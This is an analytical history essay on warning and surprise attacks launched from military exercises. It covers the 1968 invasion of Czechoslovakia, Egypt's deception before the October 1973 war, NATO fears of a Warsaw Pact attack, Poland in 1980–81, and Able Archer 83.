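These accounts agree on most of the events but disagree on whether saying that an army can invade if its leaders choose counts as a warning. Grabo has the better case, because strategic warning requires a judgment of probability. A president who read the memorandum of 2 August would have learned that the Soviet army was ready but would still have had to guess what Moscow intended to do with it.

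The CIA's defenders can argue that the Soviet leaders had probably not yet decided to invade, so nobody could have reported a date. This is a weaker excuse for not giving odds, because an analyst can judge an attack probable before the attacker has decided on it.

In August there was also reason to think the danger was not fading. A Czechoslovak party congress, due to open on 9 September, was likely to confirm the reforms, so Moscow had only a few weeks to prevent it. A CIA bulletin before the invasion called the congress a critical test. Keeping a very large force mobilized was also expensive. On 21 August, the day after the invasion began, CIA analysts suggested that this expense may have pressed the Soviet leaders either to use the force or to disband it. If the analysts had made this point two weeks earlier, it would have been a reason to distrust the quiet. A day without an attack meant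 little while the army stayed in place, as with Hitler's postponements.

### Conditioning, cover or delay

Conditioning depends on a record of harmless exercises, and in 1968 there was almost no such record. The Warsaw Pact had held joint exercises since 1962, so "manoeuvres" was a believable explanation. But Šumava, the only exercise on Czechoslovak soil that summer, had frightened people. Prague was nervous before it began and was still asking for the troops to leave weeks after it ended. Moscow wanted Dubček to worry. If it had been trying to lull Czechoslovakia, it would have kept the exercise to its announced size and taken everyone home on 1 July.

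The events of spring and early summer may have misled Western analysts in another way. Analysts explained the troop movements in May as sabre-rattling and those in June as a show of force, and no invasion followed either time. Anyone who thought that Moscow moved troops to extract concessions could easily conclude, after Čierna, that the movements had worked. This resembles conditioning, except that observers learned to expect a bluff rather than a routine exercise. The July estimate that concessions would make force unnecessary shows that American analysts reasoned this way.

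The desensitizing effect was probably modest. In their memorandum of 2 August, the CIA's analysts treated the new build-up as more dangerous than the earlier ones, so the false alarms had not made them less alert by then. Their concern peaked after four months of troop movements and fell within days of the agreement. The agreement explains this timing better than the repeated troop movements do.

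The agreement could have been a trick. Grabo cites Whaley's finding that attackers quite often make a firm decision to attack look like a bluff, so that the victim thinks there is still time to negotiate. That would explain the agreement if Moscow had already decided to invade when it signed the Bratislava declaration, but the evidence suggests it had not. CIA analysts wrote on 21 August that, by invading, Moscow seemed to have abandoned the position reached at Čierna. They noted that the Soviet leaders had interrupted their holidays to meet, and that no replacement government had appeared in Prague. The lack of a new government is poor evidence of a hasty decision, because according to Cryptologic Almanac, Czechoslovak hard-liners had promised to form one and failed when two of them switched to Dubček's side.

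Research in newly opened archives also suggests that the agreement was not a trick. Williams (1998), in *Nové zdroje o sovietskom rozhodovacom procese v priebehu československej krízy 1968*, argues that a fairly united Politburo decided to invade because it was convinced that Dubček and his colleagues were deceiving it. The CIA's analysts had supposed in 1968 that the Politburo was divided and that those who favoured a tougher policy had gained the upper hand. If Williams is right, the Soviet leaders had taken the agreement seriously enough to feel cheated. They kept the army ready in case the agreement failed, and the pause misled the West, though they may not have planned it as a deception.

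Western governments also had little use for a firmer warning, since they were not going to fight for Czechoslovakia. They did consider the possibility of an invasion. Stout (2014) recounts that a month beforehand an officer on the National Security Council staff wrote to Rostow about American and NATO military options if one took place. But an alert that could not prevent the invasion was hardly worth ordering, so an official could read the reports, believe them and still go on holiday. It is therefore hard to tell how far the relaxed mood of August reflected a lower estimate of the danger.

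At the beginning of August, the CIA saw no sign that the Czechoslovak army was preparing to fight, and when the invasion came, the party leadership asked people not to resist. The leaders had feared a repeat of 1956, when Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, so their restraint does not necessarily mean that they had thought the manoeuvres harmless.

The Šumava exercise gave the invaders more practical help. The staffs of several Pact armies practised together on the ground they would later occupy, and Soviet soldiers stayed in the country for weeks because the exercise ended slowly. At the end of July, when most of them had left, Western observers noticed that the signs marking the military routes into Czechoslovakia were still standing.

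## Egypt's repeated mobilizations and the October 1973 war

Egypt had been holding manoeuvres beside the Suez Canal for five years when it attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and it launched the attack from the latest of them. Syria attacked from the north at the same time. Israeli lookouts had watched the Egyptian army across the canal, yet on the morning of the attack the head of Israeli military intelligence still doubted that war would come. The case has become the standard example of conditioning, and it involved far more repetition than the invasion of Czechoslovakia, where the Soviet Union had held only one exercise beforehand. The exercises helped Egypt, but the Israeli officers they misled already had another reason to believe that Egypt would not fight.

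### An army that needed two days

Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in the Six-Day War of 1967, and it kept only a small regular force on each front. On the morning of the attack, the chief of staff, David Elazar, told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that reservists made up 75 per cent of the army and that calling them all up would take 24 hours (minutes in English in Center for Israel Education, *1973 Agranat Commission*, 2010). The reservists then had to travel to the front.

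Israeli plans assumed 24 to 48 hours of warning. Along the canal, about 18,000 regular troops with some 300 tanks would hold off a limited crossing, and two reserve armoured divisions would join them if a major war broke out. Major General Eli Zeira, who became head of military intelligence in October 1972, had promised 48 hours.

Egypt's plan depended on denying Israel that time. In a chapter of Rein's *Weaving the Tangled Web* (2018), a US Army collection on deception, Tal Tovy explains that Egyptian soldiers would be most vulnerable while crossing the water. They had to get five divisions across and dig in along a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep before Israel's reserves arrived. Tovy cites Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise attack, who argued that armies turn to deception when they think they are weaker. Egypt had reason to think so, since Israel had already defeated it three times.

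Israel had about ten hours' warning. On the Golan, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones. According to The Cairo Review (2023), senior generals contemplated "the destruction of the Third Temple", a phrase of the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, that likened the fall of Israel to the loss of the two ancient Jewish temples. CIA analysts (1975) judged the call-up untidy but found that it put more combat power at the front, and sooner, than the plans required. Israel recovered and was on the offensive when the fighting ended, but about 2,600 of its soldiers had died.

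### The manoeuvres by the canal

According to Tovy, the Egyptian army held manoeuvres every spring and autumn from 1968 under the name Tahrir ("liberation"). The autumn 1973 exercise was Tahrir 41, but two a year from 1968 would make it only the twelfth, so the number cannot be a simple count of the seasonal manoeuvres.

The dates of Egypt's deception plan cast doubt on Copple's view that Egypt held the manoeuvres from the start to make a yearly surge of troops look normal. Mansour (2023), in *Strategic deception in the October War*, writes that Egypt's leaders began planning the deception in May 1971. President Anwar Sadat discussed a first version with his commanders in July 1972, and the plan took effect that October, when Ahmed Ismail became minister of war. By then the army had been holding the manoeuvres for more than four years. Mansour was writing in an Egyptian weekly for the war's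 fiftieth anniversary and praises the plan's "genius", so he had no reason to date it later than it began.

The army also needed the exercises to learn how to cross the canal. Israel had built a sand rampart up to 25 metres high on its bank, and Israeli planners thought the Egyptians would need 24 to 48 hours to break through it and establish a sizeable bridgehead. Egyptian engineers found that high-pressure water pumps could cut a passage for vehicles in two hours. They used the pumps in training, but the Israelis apparently failed to see the significance. Observers who dismiss an exercise as routine may also miss what the other army is learning to do.

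Some of Egypt's false alarms were not part of any plan. Sadat declared 1971 a decisive year, and it passed without a war. Mansour, who credits the leadership with great foresight, says these early threats were mainly meant for an Egyptian public tired of the stalemate. The deception plan had to counter them by suggesting that Egypt had lost interest in fighting.

Egypt also kept calling up reservists and sending them home. Accounts of the war commonly give 20 or more such call-ups in 1973 alone. Tovy points out that Egypt's main fighting force consisted of regular soldiers and that the reservists did not belong to front-line units. The five infantry divisions that would cross the canal were already defending it. Calling up reservists or sending them home was therefore weak evidence of whether Egypt was about to attack. Applying the 1/(*n*+2) rule to the call-ups gives them too much weight.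 After 20 had ended quietly, it would put the chance of attack at the next one at 1 in 22.

### Tahrir 41

On 27 September 1973 Egypt mobilized about 140,000 reservists ahead of an exercise scheduled for 1 to 7 October. The Israelis knew the exercise's scenario, in which the Egyptian army would cross the canal, destroy the Israeli forts on the far side and reach the international border within a week. The real plan was much more modest, and Tovy regards the scenario's ambition as part of the deception. Israeli officers knew that Egypt could not conquer all of Sinai in seven days, so the scenario looked like something written for training.

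Bridging equipment was harder to explain because a convoy carrying it needed hundreds of vehicles, and one that size heading for the canal would have been a clear sign of a crossing. The Egyptians started moving the equipment several weeks before the exercise. Each convoy drove to the canal zone, hid part of its load there and drove back west. They repeated this several times in different sectors until everything needed for the first stage of the crossing was on the west bank. An observer counting trucks would have seen them arrive and leave, as in any exercise.

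On 4 October the army released many of the reservists, and the general staff announced that the rest would go home when the exercise ended. The only available figure for the release is 20,000, which an unsigned website, yom-kippur-1973.info, attributes to the Egyptian media. If that figure is right, six out of every seven reservists stayed with their units.

The army tried to look idle. It invited soldiers to sign up for the pilgrimage to Mecca and sent the messages on open channels, where Israeli listeners would pick them up. Courses continued as usual. Until the morning of 6 October, Israeli lookouts could see Egyptian soldiers without helmets or weapons swimming and fishing in the canal. According to the same website, some of them were in special squads ordered to behave this way. Egypt's foreign ministry announced that Princess Margaret, the British queen's sister, would visit on 7 October,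 and kept arranging the details with the British embassy.

Very few Egyptians knew that the exercise was cover for an attack. Division commanders learned the date of the attack on 3 October, and brigade and battalion commanders on 5 October. Several ministers, including the foreign minister, were abroad when the war began, and Tovy says that Sadat had kept the foreign minister out of the deception. The secrecy helped the deception because almost everyone Israel might overhear believed that the army was on an exercise and talked accordingly.

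### The review of 5 October

Israeli military intelligence saw most of this. On 30 September the general staff heard that the Syrian army was in position for war and that Egypt would start a large exercise the next day, and concluded that Egypt was not planning to attack. On 5 October, about 24 hours before the war, the intelligence directorate distributed a review listing many signs that the Egyptian and Syrian armies had finished preparing to attack. In paragraph 40, its analysts wrote that Egypt had probably not changed its view of the balance of forces, and that "the probability that they intend to resume fighting is low".

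Five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria in the research division considered war either certain or highly likely. The ministers and generals who read the official estimate did not know this, because it did not mention any disagreement.

By then Israel also had evidence that no Egyptian exercise could explain. On the night of 4–5 October, it learned from intercepted messages that the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families from Syria. This was close to a discriminating indicator, since a government has little reason to fly out families because an ally is holding manoeuvres. The news troubled Zeira, who had no good explanation for it, but he kept his estimate. That afternoon another warning arrived, which Amos Gilboa, a former head of the research division, calls crucial and "of a very rare kind" in *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*. He blames the failure to heed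 it on both the analysts' fixed ideas and the lack of close, continuing discussion between the intelligence chiefs and the chief of staff.

Despite the low estimate of the likelihood of war, Elazar put the regular forces on high alert on 5 October and reinforced both fronts. In *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, a study of these decisions for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Shmuel Even argues that this was far from enough, partly because Elazar and Dayan overestimated how long the regulars could hold out alone. Neither the exercise nor the low estimate explains that mistake. A commander who thinks his standing army can contain an attack sees less need for early warning and may wait for stronger signs of war before calling up reservists.

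The estimate changed only that night. In London Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, met Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's late president Gamal Abdel Nasser and a secret Israeli source. According to Zamir's report, translated in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, Marwan put the chance that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day towards evening at 99 per cent. They attacked at about two in the afternoon. Israel had already received a report that a war might develop out of a large Egyptian exercise. When Zamir's side reminded Marwan of it, he replied that this was what was happening.

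Meir's military secretary woke her with the news at ten to four in the morning. When she met her advisers at about eight, Zeira agreed that the Egyptians were technically ready for war but doubted that Sadat would attack. Elazar wanted to call up 200,000 reservists. Dayan preferred 50,000 to 60,000, because a general mobilization would look as if Israel were starting the war. Elazar answered that people would say so anyway, and that it was better to be blamed and win. Meir sided with Elazar.

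### The Concept

The wording of paragraph 40 came from a theory that Israelis later called "the Concept". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it could strike targets deep inside Israel, especially air bases, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Such strikes would require long-range aircraft or missiles, which Israeli intelligence did not expect Egypt to have in service before 1975 or 1976.

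The theory rested on good information about what Egyptian leaders had believed. In 1967 Israeli pilots had destroyed hundreds of Egyptian aircraft on the ground, and in 1970 they had bombed the Egyptian heartland. Egyptian generals did not want to go through this again, and in January 1972 most of them advised Sadat against an early war.

Sadat overruled them that October. He chose to fight with the weapons he had and dismissed his war minister, who wanted to wait. His troops would seize a narrow strip of Sinai, stay under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and use portable anti-tank weapons against Israeli tanks. He hoped the shock would restart diplomacy. This plan did not require Egypt to bomb Israel, so the condition in the Concept no longer applied, but Israeli intelligence kept watching for the aircraft and missiles that Sadat had decided to do without.

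The Egyptians knew roughly what the Israelis believed, because Israeli leaders explained it in interviews. To support those beliefs, the deception team spread reports that Egyptian equipment had been in poor repair since the Soviet advisers left in 1972, and rumours that Egypt and Syria were quarrelling. Tovy cannot say whether Egypt's talks with the United States in 1973 were part of the deception or a genuine attempt at a settlement, because the Egyptian archives are closed.

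Once officers accepted the Concept, they had to explain any military preparation as something other than war. They attributed Egypt's preparations to the exercise and Syria's to Arab nervousness. According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir*, intelligence officers told the cabinet that the Syrian alert "stems from their fear of us".

Earlier war scares had made the Concept look reliable. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* has the best record of one. In November 1972 Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. At a consultation on 1 December, Zeira said the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal was "close to zero". Elazar accepted this but wanted to prepare anyway, because Sadat could do "illogical and stupid things". Two days later several ministers objected to relying so heavily on logic, and Meir told them, "It isn't logical,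 it shouldn't happen, but it might." In the following weeks Israel learned that Sadat had given up the plan for the time being.

The report had probably been accurate, as many of Oster's dates had been. But the quiet that followed seemed to confirm the theory behind Zeira's estimate. The files also show that the Concept did not keep Israel's leaders from imagining an attack. They discussed one at length, including a joint assault by Egypt and Syria, and decided that it was unlikely.

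### Blue-White and the Independence Day parade

The next alarm came in the spring of 1973, and historians disagree about what happened. In the version Tovy follows, Israel received reports from April that Egypt would attack around the middle of May. Egypt was moving artillery and bridging equipment to the canal. The army went on high alert under the code name Blue-White and began mobilizing reservists. It formed a new armoured division, moved emergency stores closer to the front and revised its plans for fighting on two fronts. Zeira insisted the probability of war was extremely low. No attack came, and his standing in the army rose. By October, on this view, those who had feared war in May had less credibility, and leaders did not want to pay for another mobilization.

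In a second version, popular in Israel, Egypt and Syria were about to attack and the alert deterred them. That would make Blue-White a self-defeating warning.

Gelber (2013), in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, rejects both versions. He compares Israeli memories with the minutes of government and general staff meetings, and with Egyptian memoirs on how Egypt prepared for war and chose the date. He concludes that Egypt and Syria were not about to attack in May, and that nobody in the Israeli leadership thought war imminent. The reservists came for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. The arrival in Egypt of Mirage aircraft from Libya and Hunter aircraft from Iraq in April did worry the leadership, because it met the Concept's condition for war. In response, Israel shared its information with the White House and the CIA and revised its military plans down to divisional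 level. The government then directed the army to be ready for war at the end of the summer.

The measures in Tovy's account fit Gelber's explanation quite well. An army that expects an attack within two weeks does not set up a new armoured division, which takes much longer, and moving stores forward helps only over months. Minutes are also better evidence of what leaders thought than memoirs written after a national disaster by people with reputations to defend.

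Even so, the minutes cannot rule out a cry-wolf effect in October, because that depends on how people remembered May. By the autumn, officers may have recalled a war scare in which Zeira had been right. Gelber's findings do weaken the claim that the cost of the false alarm made leaders reluctant to mobilize. Tovy, who accepts the alert as real, gives no figure for its cost, and if the reservists came for a parade, the alarm did not cause their lost working days. Some of the spending may even have helped in October, when reservists needed those forward stores.

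Gelber's account also makes the October failure harder to excuse. If the Concept had collapsed in April and the government had ordered the army to prepare for war by the end of the summer, then the leadership's own orders gave it reason to take an Egyptian build-up seriously in late September. By the 5 October review, analysts were using the old reasoning again.

### Zeira and the listening devices

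Another explanation concerns Zeira's control of a secret eavesdropping system that Israelis called the "special means". The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) summarizes research on the system by Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of the war. Battery-operated devices, buried in the sand outside Cairo and attached to telephone and cable lines, reportedly let Israel hear both phone calls and conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. Egypt obtained one of the devices a few months before the war. To protect the others, officials limited their use and gave Zeira sole authority to switch them on.

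When Egypt's Tahrir 41 exercise began on 1 October, several officers repeatedly asked Zeira to turn on the warning devices, but he refused until the morning of 6 October. When Dayan and Elazar asked whether the devices were on, he told them they were. They thought the devices had picked up nothing alarming. According to The Forward's *In the Trenches Panic and Disillusionment*, both men were uneasy about the build-up but accepted Zeira's estimate because they trusted the devices to warn them.

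Elazar believed that he had a source close to the Egyptian high command and that it was silent. This gave him a reason to wait, and it explains his caution better than years of exercises do. It is less certain whether the devices would have produced a warning. So few Egyptians knew the date before 3 October that the lines might have carried little except talk of manoeuvres, though more officers knew in the last three days. Gilboa, who reviewed the debate, thinks the affair important but sees no particular lesson in it for intelligence work.

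Bar-Joseph calls Zeira's conduct a mystery that historians are unlikely to solve fully. A psychological study suggests that he had little tolerance for ambiguity and great confidence in Israel's military superiority. But in December 1972 he told the cabinet that "in our region, logic doesn't always work", which does not fit that description. Others shared his estimate. On the morning of the attack, Dayan reported that the Americans still saw no preparations for war.

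In 1993 Zeira blamed the Mossad, claiming that Marwan had been a double agent. If so, Marwan's warnings were part of Egypt's deception. Most Israeli intelligence officers reject this claim. Marwan gave his information late and with the wrong hour, but he gave the correct day and the approximate depth of the Egyptian advance. Revealing these would have been dangerous for Egypt, because Israel could call up its reserves.

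### How much the exercises explain

Under public pressure, the government set up a commission of inquiry under Chief Justice Shimon Agranat in November 1973. After 140 sessions, it published a partial report on 1 April 1974. *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*, from the Israel State Archives, recounts the cabinet's reaction. The commission found that military intelligence had misjudged the reports it received because it clung to the Concept. It recommended removing Zeira, his head of research Aryeh Shalev, and Elazar. It found no fault with Dayan and praised Meir's conduct in the last days before the war. Elazar protested that the commission had judged him and Dayan by different standards. The report caused a public outcry, and Meir resigned.

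The commission gave the exercises a secondary role. In its view, intelligence officers were ready to find excuses for the enemy's deployment, and the "large exercise" was the excuse Egypt offered. This seems about right, because the exercise alone did not reassure people who were unsure of the Concept. According to the Wilson Quarterly, many Israeli officers began to worry on 1 October because Egypt was holding a large exercise, and the Soviet Union had used one to invade Czechoslovakia. The five analysts who expected war had watched the same years of manoeuvres as Zeira. Habituation would also predict that the directorate had stopped paying attention, but the long list in the 5 October review shows that it had not.

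Tovy describes no series of exercises on the Syrian front, and he thinks Syria's deception was much less sophisticated than Egypt's. The Syrian army stood on alert all year, within a few kilometres of Israeli lines. That may also have dulled observers, since an army that is always ready to attack gives little sign when it decides to. But Israeli commanders in the north were worried, especially after an air battle on 13 September in which Israel shot down 12 Syrian aircraft. They laid new minefields and received another armoured brigade. They still did not expect a full-scale war, because they believed that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The surprise in the north therefore depended on Israel's judgment about Egypt and did not require Syrian manoeuvres.

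Evidence from the Egyptian side supports the same conclusion. On the night before the attack, Marwan told Zamir that the Egyptians were surprised that Israel had not responded to their preparations. They supposed that the Israelis either felt strong enough to crush an attack or did not understand how serious the situation was. Planners who had relied on five years of exercises to dull Israel's reactions would have expected it not to respond.

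Egypt's repeated exercises probably did little to create Zeira's belief that Egypt would not fight, but they spared him from having to reconsider it. Without the Tahrir exercise, he would have had to explain why Egypt had massed most of its army on the canal, and "low probability" would have been much harder to defend against doubtful colleagues. The history of autumn manoeuvres gave him an explanation that had been correct in every earlier year. If Elazar had thought war even moderately likely, he might have called up part of the reserves on 5 October, when they could still have reached the front in time.

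After the war, the commission recommended ending military intelligence's monopoly on national estimates, and the army set up a unit to argue against accepted views. Shalev's later book, *Israel's Intelligence Assessment before the Yom Kippur War* (INSS), considers what kinds of estimate a government should not ask of its intelligence service. The trauma also biased military intelligence toward suspicion. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin the talks that led to peace, it still thought the visit might be a deception.

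## Cold War fears of an attack launched from an exercise

In the 1970s NATO had Israel's problem on a larger scale. It had promised to defend West Germany at its eastern border, but much of the force it needed was stationed elsewhere in peacetime. Most of the Dutch corps assigned to northern Germany lived in the Netherlands, and American reinforcements would have to fly across the Atlantic and collect their tanks from depots. Every year, Warsaw Pact exercises took large Soviet forces out of their barracks and brought them to readiness near the border. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the crossing of the Suez Canal, some Western officers feared that one year those forces would cross the border and attack.

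The extreme case was the "standing start", an attack by troops at their ordinary peacetime strength, with no reservists called up and no reinforcements brought forward. Troops on exercise would have a slight advantage over a standing start, because they would already be in the field with their command posts working, and everyone would know of a harmless reason for their presence.

### Days of warning

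According to the CIA's *Soviet Concepts for Initial Military Operations Against NATO in Central Europe* (1977), American analysts had once taken the main threat to be an offensive by 85 to 90 divisions after weeks of preparation. In a 1975 national estimate, analysts dropped that assumption and judged that the Warsaw Pact might attack without first bringing large reinforcements from the Soviet Union. They had some older evidence for this. A CIA memorandum of June 1968, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces*, reported that Moscow had revised its war plan in the early 1960s to give the opening offensive to the forces already in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland.

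Lieutenant General James Hollingsworth, whom the US Army had asked to survey its forces in Europe, reported in 1976 that they were badly prepared for an attack with little notice. In January 1977 Senators Sam Nunn and Dewey Bartlett told the Senate that the Pact could launch a devastating invasion with only a few days' warning. They wanted NATO to strengthen the troops already in Germany, because reinforcements might arrive too late for the decisive battle. *An Assessment of Soviet Forces Facing NATO* (Braddock, 1977) considered a surprise attack that used only the forces in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. A paper for the US Army Russian Institute drew on open Soviet writings to argue that the Pact might strike at short notice with nuclear weapons from the outset, and that NATO was preparing for the wrong first battle.

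In April 1978 the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated how much warning the West would have of a Warsaw Pact attack, in national estimate 4-1-78, the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Concepts and Capabilities for Going to War in Europe* (1978). They worked out how long the Pact would need to prepare attacks of different sizes and subtracted the time Western intelligence would take to notice. The estimate measures the larger attacks in "fronts", Soviet wartime commands of about 400,000 men each.

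| Attacking force | Divisions | Minimum preparation | Expected warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing start | 10–15 Soviet, several East German | Under 24 hours | Hours, possibly with no firm judgment before the attack |
| Two fronts | About 40 | 4 days | 3 days or more |
| Three fronts | 50–60 | 8 days | 7 days or more |
| Five fronts | About 90 | 2 weeks | About 12 days |

The agencies agreed that there was "virtually no chance" of an attack from a standing start, and that the Pact would prefer to have at least three fronts ready. They disagreed about why it might attack with only two. The CIA and the State Department's analysts thought Moscow would do so only if it believed that NATO was about to attack. The military agencies thought it might also do so to forestall a NATO mobilization during a political dispute. If so, a precautionary Western alert could cause the war it was meant to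 prevent. Army intelligence thought an attack most likely four to eight days after preparations began, when the balance of forces would favour the Pact most, while the others expected at least eight days of preparation.

"Warning" in these figures meant only that the agencies would report that the Pact was taking steps to enable it to go to war soon and that events had made war more likely. They did not expect to be able to say at first when, where or whether it would attack. This was a more realistic promise than the few hours' notice in the 1966 estimate, but governments would still have to judge whether the Pact was preparing to attack, preparing to defend itself or trying to improve its bargaining position.

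### Too small to win or too large to hide

The main argument against this fear was that a force small enough to attack by surprise would be too weak to win. Soviet divisions in Central Europe could leave their barracks within two hours, but each front needed some 100,000 men and 60,000 vehicles to supply and repair it, and most of these came from the civilian economy. An attack without prior mobilization would begin with incomplete supply lines and would have no command above the field armies for several days. NATO would start mobilizing at almost the same moment. More than half the Pact divisions in Central Europe were East European, and Moscow could hardly count on allies it had not warned. Soviet nuclear forces would also be unready if the war escalated.

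Correcting these weaknesses would take a mobilization that nobody could miss. To attack with three fronts after eight days, the Pact would have to call up about 600,000 men and fill out some 30 understrength divisions. Call-ups of this kind had alerted CIA analysts in the summer of 1968. The agencies thought the Pact could not disguise even a standing-start attack by about 15 divisions as an exercise for long. They added that Soviet planners, if forced to choose, would probably prefer superior numbers to surprise.

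An army could partly avoid the dilemma by preparing slowly. The Pact might mobilize its supply units a few at a time over weeks or months, and the agencies admitted that such steps would be hard to tell from routine improvements or exercises. They still expected to detect the final move to readiness within a day, because the Pact would put off general mobilization until the end. By then, they said, they would already have issued warnings, "probably repeatedly". They meant this to reassure, but repeated warnings can also lose readers' trust. The Laos forecasts of 1969 had lost it within eight weeks, and a European crisis lasting months would have tried readers' patience far more.

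The agencies also judged danger by how far the Pact departed from its normal activity, so the Pact could have tried to slowly expand what counted as normal. This would probably have gained it a day or two. Egypt could attack from an exercise because its crossing force was already in place and made up mostly of regular troops. The Pact's plans, however, called for hundreds of thousands of reservists, and it could not call up that many every autumn without wrecking its economy.

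Some disagreed with this view. *Mearsheimer's Folly*, an article in Military Strategy Magazine, disputes the American political scientist John Mearsheimer's argument that NATO could have stopped a quick Soviet offensive. It argues that the Pact would have won a conventional war even from a standing start, by outlasting NATO. It also describes British fears that the Pact could prepare a full-scale attack in 15 days or less, partly unnoticed, while political caution delayed NATO's mobilization. If the Pact could have outlasted NATO, the American agencies underestimated an attack from a standing start. But their estimate rested mainly on the caution of Soviet leaders, who may not have believed the Pact could win that way.

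### Warning that nobody uses

The American political scientist Richard Betts focused on political caution in his book *Surprise Attack* (1982). He studied sudden attacks since the 1930s and concluded that the victims had usually received warning but were slow to believe it, or believed it and still put off mobilizing, as Israel had. Improving intelligence would therefore not solve NATO's problem. He wanted defences that depended less on sixteen governments agreeing promptly to mobilize.

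The 1978 figures show how a delay could weaken NATO's defense. According to a classified Soviet assessment from 1974, NATO could have covering troops in forward positions within six hours, but would need a day and a half to two days to deploy its leading combat units. Another Soviet assessment estimated that NATO could have more than 35 divisions in Central Europe after five days, counting the French. Soviet planners tended to overrate their opponents, so these estimates are generous. With seven days' warning, NATO's governments could spend two days arguing and still have that force in place when three fronts attacked, but with three days' warning, the same delay would leave only one day, too little to deploy even the leading combat units.

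More warning also tended to mean vaguer warning. In the CIA's *Warning of War in Europe* (June 1984), American analysts expected warning to be ambiguous and to arrive in increments, so a government waiting for a single clear alarm might never recognize one. Fear of an attack launched from an exercise pushed NATO to store more equipment in Germany for arriving American divisions, and it gave Western diplomats a reason to seek agreements that both sides would announce their manoeuvres.

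### Poland, 1980–1981

Events in Poland soon tested American warning. Strikes there in the summer of 1980 produced Solidarity, an independent trade union that gained millions of members within months, and Moscow pressed the Polish government to suppress it. The Warsaw Pact planned an exercise called Soyuz-80 in Poland for December. Colonel Ryszard Kukliński, a Polish staff officer who spied for the CIA, reported that 18 divisions, 15 of them Soviet, were to be ready by 8 December to enter the country under the name of the exercise.

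The analysts of 1978 had considered that a staff officer inside the Pact might report its plans directly, as this one did, but thought such a report would be hard to evaluate on its own. This time the report matched signs of rising readiness among Soviet units near Poland. President Jimmy Carter warned the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, privately and then in public. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought that American silence had made the invasion of Czechoslovakia easier and wanted as much publicity as possible. The Pact's leaders met in Moscow on 5 December, and no invasion came on the 8th.

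In March 1981 the Pact began another exercise, Soyuz-81, in and around Poland, and extended it into April. Washington again warned against an intervention, which again did not happen. During the exercise, Soviet leaders secretly met Polish leaders at Brest, just across the Soviet border, and pressed them to impose martial law. Moscow benefited from looking dangerous, as it had with the Šumava exercise in 1968, and did not try to lull anyone.

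Whether the December warning was a false alarm or helped prevent the invasion it predicted depends on why Brezhnev held back. Stanisław Kania, the Polish party leader, later said he had persuaded Brezhnev by warning of a national uprising and promising that the Poles would restore order themselves. Brezhnev agreed to stay out unless matters became worse. Kania had an obvious interest in this version, but the size of the Soviet force supports it. American analysts thought the Soviet army would need about 30 divisions to subdue a Poland that resisted. Eighteen divisions were suited to supporting a Polish crackdown, which the Polish leaders were not ready to carry out in December. Carter's warnings may have led Brezhnev to expect worse consequences from an invasion, though Kania's refusal alone seems enough to explain why he held back.

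The alarms of 1981 look more like ordinary false alarms. On 10 December that year, according to Soviet Politburo minutes, KGB chief Yuri Andropov told colleagues that Moscow would not send troops even if Solidarity took control of Poland. Three days later Poland's leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, imposed martial law using Polish forces.

This surprised Washington, even though Kukliński had been passing on the plans for martial law until he fled the country in November. American officials had spent a year looking for a Soviet invasion, and each exercise drew their attention back to the Soviet divisions. But the Polish army carried out the crackdown, and it needed no exercise to bring troops into the country.

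### NATO's turn

Two years later, a NATO exercise caused alarm. Soviet officers had long rehearsed for an attack from the West. An analyst's memorandum in the CIA's files (1978) describes the usual script of Warsaw Pact exercises, in which tension rises, NATO makes preparations that the Soviets believe they can detect, and NATO then generally attacks first. The Wilson Center's *Task for the Operational Command Staff Exercise Soyuz-75 for the 4th Army* (1975) gives the orders for one such exercise. The "Westerners" open the war at six in the morning on 17 March, lose the battle on the border, retreat 15 to 70 kilometres into West Germany and decide to use nuclear weapons.

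NATO's scripts made the Soviet Union the attacker. Able Archer 83, which closed the alliance's autumn manoeuvres, was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters exchanged messages and orders but their armies did not move. In the scenario described in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), wars between Soviet and American clients spread from Yemen, Syria and Iran. Soviet troops invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November they cross into West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO responds with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on East European cities. The staffs practised requesting, approving and passing on the orders to fire.

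The real exercise lasted from 7 to 11 November 1983, two months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and about two weeks after the United States invaded Grenada. The first new American medium-range missiles were due in Western Europe the same month. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was in hospital.

The autumn manoeuvres also had unfamiliar features, according to the NATO and US Air Force records cited in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015). Before Able Archer, 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in radio silence. During the exercise, commanders moved from their permanent war headquarters to alternate ones and tried new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Messages moved simulated forces through every stage of alert, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

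### What the President's advisers concluded

American intelligence agencies at first played down the Soviet reaction. In two special estimates in 1984, they said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they treated statements to the contrary as propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, later reviewed hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. Its report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), stayed secret until October 2015.

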